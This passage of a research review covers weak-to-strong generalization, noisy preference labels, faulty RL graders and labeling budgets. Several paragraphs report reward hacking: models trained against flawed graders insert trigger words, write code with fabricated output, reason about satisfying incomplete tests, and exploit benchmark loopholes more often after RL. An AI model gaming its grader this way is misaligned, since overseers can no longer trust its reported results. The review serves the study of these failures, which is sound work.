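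The share recovered can exceed 100%, which means the student outperforms the same model trained on correct labels. With the 2025 study's own method, the 70-billion-parameter Llama reached about 120% on both mathematics tests. *EnsemW2S* (2025), which uses groups of weak models as supervisors, also exceeded 100% when GPT-2-medium supervised GPT-2-large. Its method brought no improvement when the smallest GPT-2 supervised much larger models that were trained on easy examples and tested on hard ones.

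*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) varied the sizes of both supervisor and student, using another training method. Supervisors closer in size to the student gave larger improvements. A 7-billion-parameter student also gained more from a 3-billion supervisor than a 3-billion student gained from a 1.5-billion one. Both the size gap and the student's size differ between these pairs, so the comparison doesn't show which matters more. No replication published in 2026 or earlier appears to have varied student size over as wide a range as Burns and colleagues did.

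### Wrong preference labels

Burns and colleagues' ChatGPT preference experiment is still the widest comparison of reward models of different sizes trained on wrong labels. Studies with randomly swapped preferences have compared models from different families and found mixed results. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested only an 8-billion-parameter Llama. With half its labels replaced at random, the model still chose the better answer 75.7% of the time on a standard benchmark, compared with 53.2% when all labels were random.

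*Aligning to Illusions* tested which pairs are most harmful to mislabel, using models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Swapping the preference on the 30% of pairs with the smallest difference in quality scores nearly destroyed the signal at both sizes, while swapping the 30% with the largest difference left it mostly intact. Greater model size did not protect against concentrated errors, though the test covered only these two architectures.

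People are likely to make mistakes on such close pairs. In the same study, 50 participants chose between two answers and then, on some trials, had to justify the one they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91% of these switches. Ordinary accuracy checks can also miss the damage from wrong labels. When a tenth of the training preferences were swapped at random, the smaller reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, but its preference changed on 11% of test pairs.

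### Faulty graders in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers and a grader rewards some of them. The grader may be a set of software tests, a program that compares answers with a reference, or another model. It can pass wrong answers or reject right ones. If both kinds of error are random, the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers shrinks by the factor

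$$J = 1 - (\text{share of wrong answers passed}) - (\text{share of right answers rejected}).$$

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that random errors mainly slow learning as long as $J$ is positive. If the grader errs 20% of the time in each direction, $J$ is 0.6, the same as $1-2e$ for two-class labels with an error rate of $e = 0.2$.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems. When they reversed the rewards of all the answers to a problem at once, with a probability of 30%, the final score was only about 2 points below the clean run's 89.0. Reversing the rewards of individual answers did more harm, cutting the best score from 90.0 to 86.4 at a rate of 10%. When they replaced the tests with a model that judged the code, the best score was 87.1 with a 30-billion-parameter grader but only 70.4 with a 4-billion-parameter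 one. Each result comes from a single run, and the two graders may differ in the kind of errors they make as well as the number.

Systematic errors can be far worse than these random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a grader that passed any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model added it to mostly correct work and stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code with made-up output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. The share of wrong answers the grader passed at the start did not predict which of these outcomes would occur.

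*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty graders and concludes that the damage depends less on the error rate than on whether the model can find and repeat the error. This is a reason to expect larger models to do worse with systematic errors, since a weak model may never produce the answers that a faulty grader wrongly rewards. But 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used Qwen, and few used models above 32 billion parameters.

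In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models, including four Qwen coding models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, against incomplete software tests. They observed that larger models trained on faulty rewards began to reason explicitly about the grader and how to satisfy it. That fits the worry that more capable models may learn to exploit flawed supervision, but they point out that a model can also use such reasoning to write correct programs.

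Differences in pretraining can outweigh differences in size. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were reversed. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of about the same size, collapsed when 30% were reversed. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* changed the pretraining while holding size fixed. After more pretraining on mathematical text and fine-tuning on worked solutions, a 3-billion-parameter Llama improved even when 70% of the reference answers were wrong, while the ordinary instruction-tuned version did not.

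*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) controlled this even more tightly by giving two training checkpoints of the same 7-billion-parameter model the same answers and the same random rewards. The outcomes differed, and model size can't explain the difference.

Some apparent robustness may not come from learning from the rewards. *Spurious Rewards* found that a Qwen mathematics model gained 21.4 points when trained with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones. Gupta and Joshi discuss one possible explanation, which is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of them word for word, while a Llama model of similar size could complete only 3.8%.

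Studies also disagree about how harmful noise is. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used reference answers that were written by models and checked to be wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. They explain the milder results in other studies by noting that these wrong answers followed the model's own errors, while the other studies mostly flipped rewards at random.

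Tests of finished models don't settle the effect of size either. In *SpecBench* (2026), stronger coding agents had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests, contrary to the worry, but they were not trained on those tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) does not infer a general effect of scale from comparisons between models. It cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time, while a version with further reinforcement learning did so 13.9% of the time, a difference that comes from training.

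### What a labeling budget buys

Suppose a developer has $10,000 to spend on two-class labels. Cheap labels cost $1 each and are wrong 20% of the time. Careful labels cost $4 each and are wrong 5% of the time. The developer can buy 10,000 cheap labels or 2,500 careful ones.

If the errors are random, $D$ labels with error rate $e$ are about as useful as $D(1-2e)^2$ correct ones. The cheap set is equivalent to 3,600 correct labels and the careful set to 2,025, so the cheap set is better. Careful labels would be the better choice only if they cost less than 2.25 times as much as cheap ones. If unlabeled examples are free, buying three cheap labels per example and taking the majority is also worse than buying one label per example. It lowers the error rate to 10.4% but leaves only 3,333 examples, equivalent to about 2,090 correct labels.

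Now suppose the errors are predictable. Each labeler always mislabels certain recognizable kinds of example and labels everything else correctly. These kinds make up 20% of the data for the cheap labeler and 5% for the careful one. A student that learns to recognize them gets them all wrong, however many labels it has.

The table gives the error on correctly labeled test examples for the simple linear classifier from the discussion of feature quality, with 10,000 features and a class separation $\|\mu\|$ of 2.

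| Labels | Errors | $10,000 | $100,000 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, 20% wrong | Random | 6.2% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Careful, 5% wrong | Random | 9.0% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Cheap, 20% wrong | Predictable | 23.2% | 22.0% | 21.8% |
| Careful, 5% wrong | Predictable | 12.7% | 7.7% | 7.2% |

When label errors are random, cheap and more expensive labels eventually lead to the same result, and the cheap ones reach it sooner. When the errors are predictable, spending ten times as much on cheap labels lowers the model's error by barely one point.

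Real labelers make both random and predictable mistakes, and the mix matters more as a developer's budget grows. If the same share of each labeler's mistakes is predictable, careful labels are the better purchase on a $10,000 budget once that share passes about 22%. On a $100,000 budget the threshold is only about 2%, because the random errors have nearly averaged out and the predictable ones have not.

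The calculation is pessimistic about pretrained students, which may already know the right answer for the mislabeled kinds of example. The language tasks of Burns and colleagues show that such students don't always abandon that answer when trained on wrong labels. The calculation also assumes that the student can recognize the mislabeled kinds. A larger student is more likely to recognize them, as with the closed-top 4s, so a cheap labeler that makes consistent mistakes can harm it more.

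*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) reports a similar comparison on real models, with budgets from $5 to $4,097 to spend on accurate or weak labels, which had different prices. These are the best accuracies for one of its methods, fine-tuning in stages with a confidence loss.

| Budget | Weak labels at $0.01 | Weak labels at $0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 69% | 50% |
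| $65 | 75% | 54% |
| $257 | 76% | 61% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 81% |
| $4,097 | 86% | 86% |

Cheap weak labels helped a lot on a small budget but not at all on the largest, where the best runs used only accurate labels. On budgets in between, a mixture did best when weak labels cost a cent each. A result from Burns and colleagues suggests why a few accurate labels can help so much. A linear classifier trained on correct labels reached 72% on a strong model's original features, but 78% after the model had been fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning on correct labels throughout reached 82%. The weak labels had made the right answer easier to read from the model's features, even though its predictions still contained some of the supervisor's errors.

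A developer can also choose which examples to label. Shin and colleagues argue that the useful ones contain both an easy pattern and a hard one. They estimate how common such examples are in each data source from the supervisor's confidence and from how closely the examples it is confident about resemble those it is not. Their algorithm then takes more data from the sources where these examples seem most common, while occasionally sampling the others in case the first estimates were wrong.
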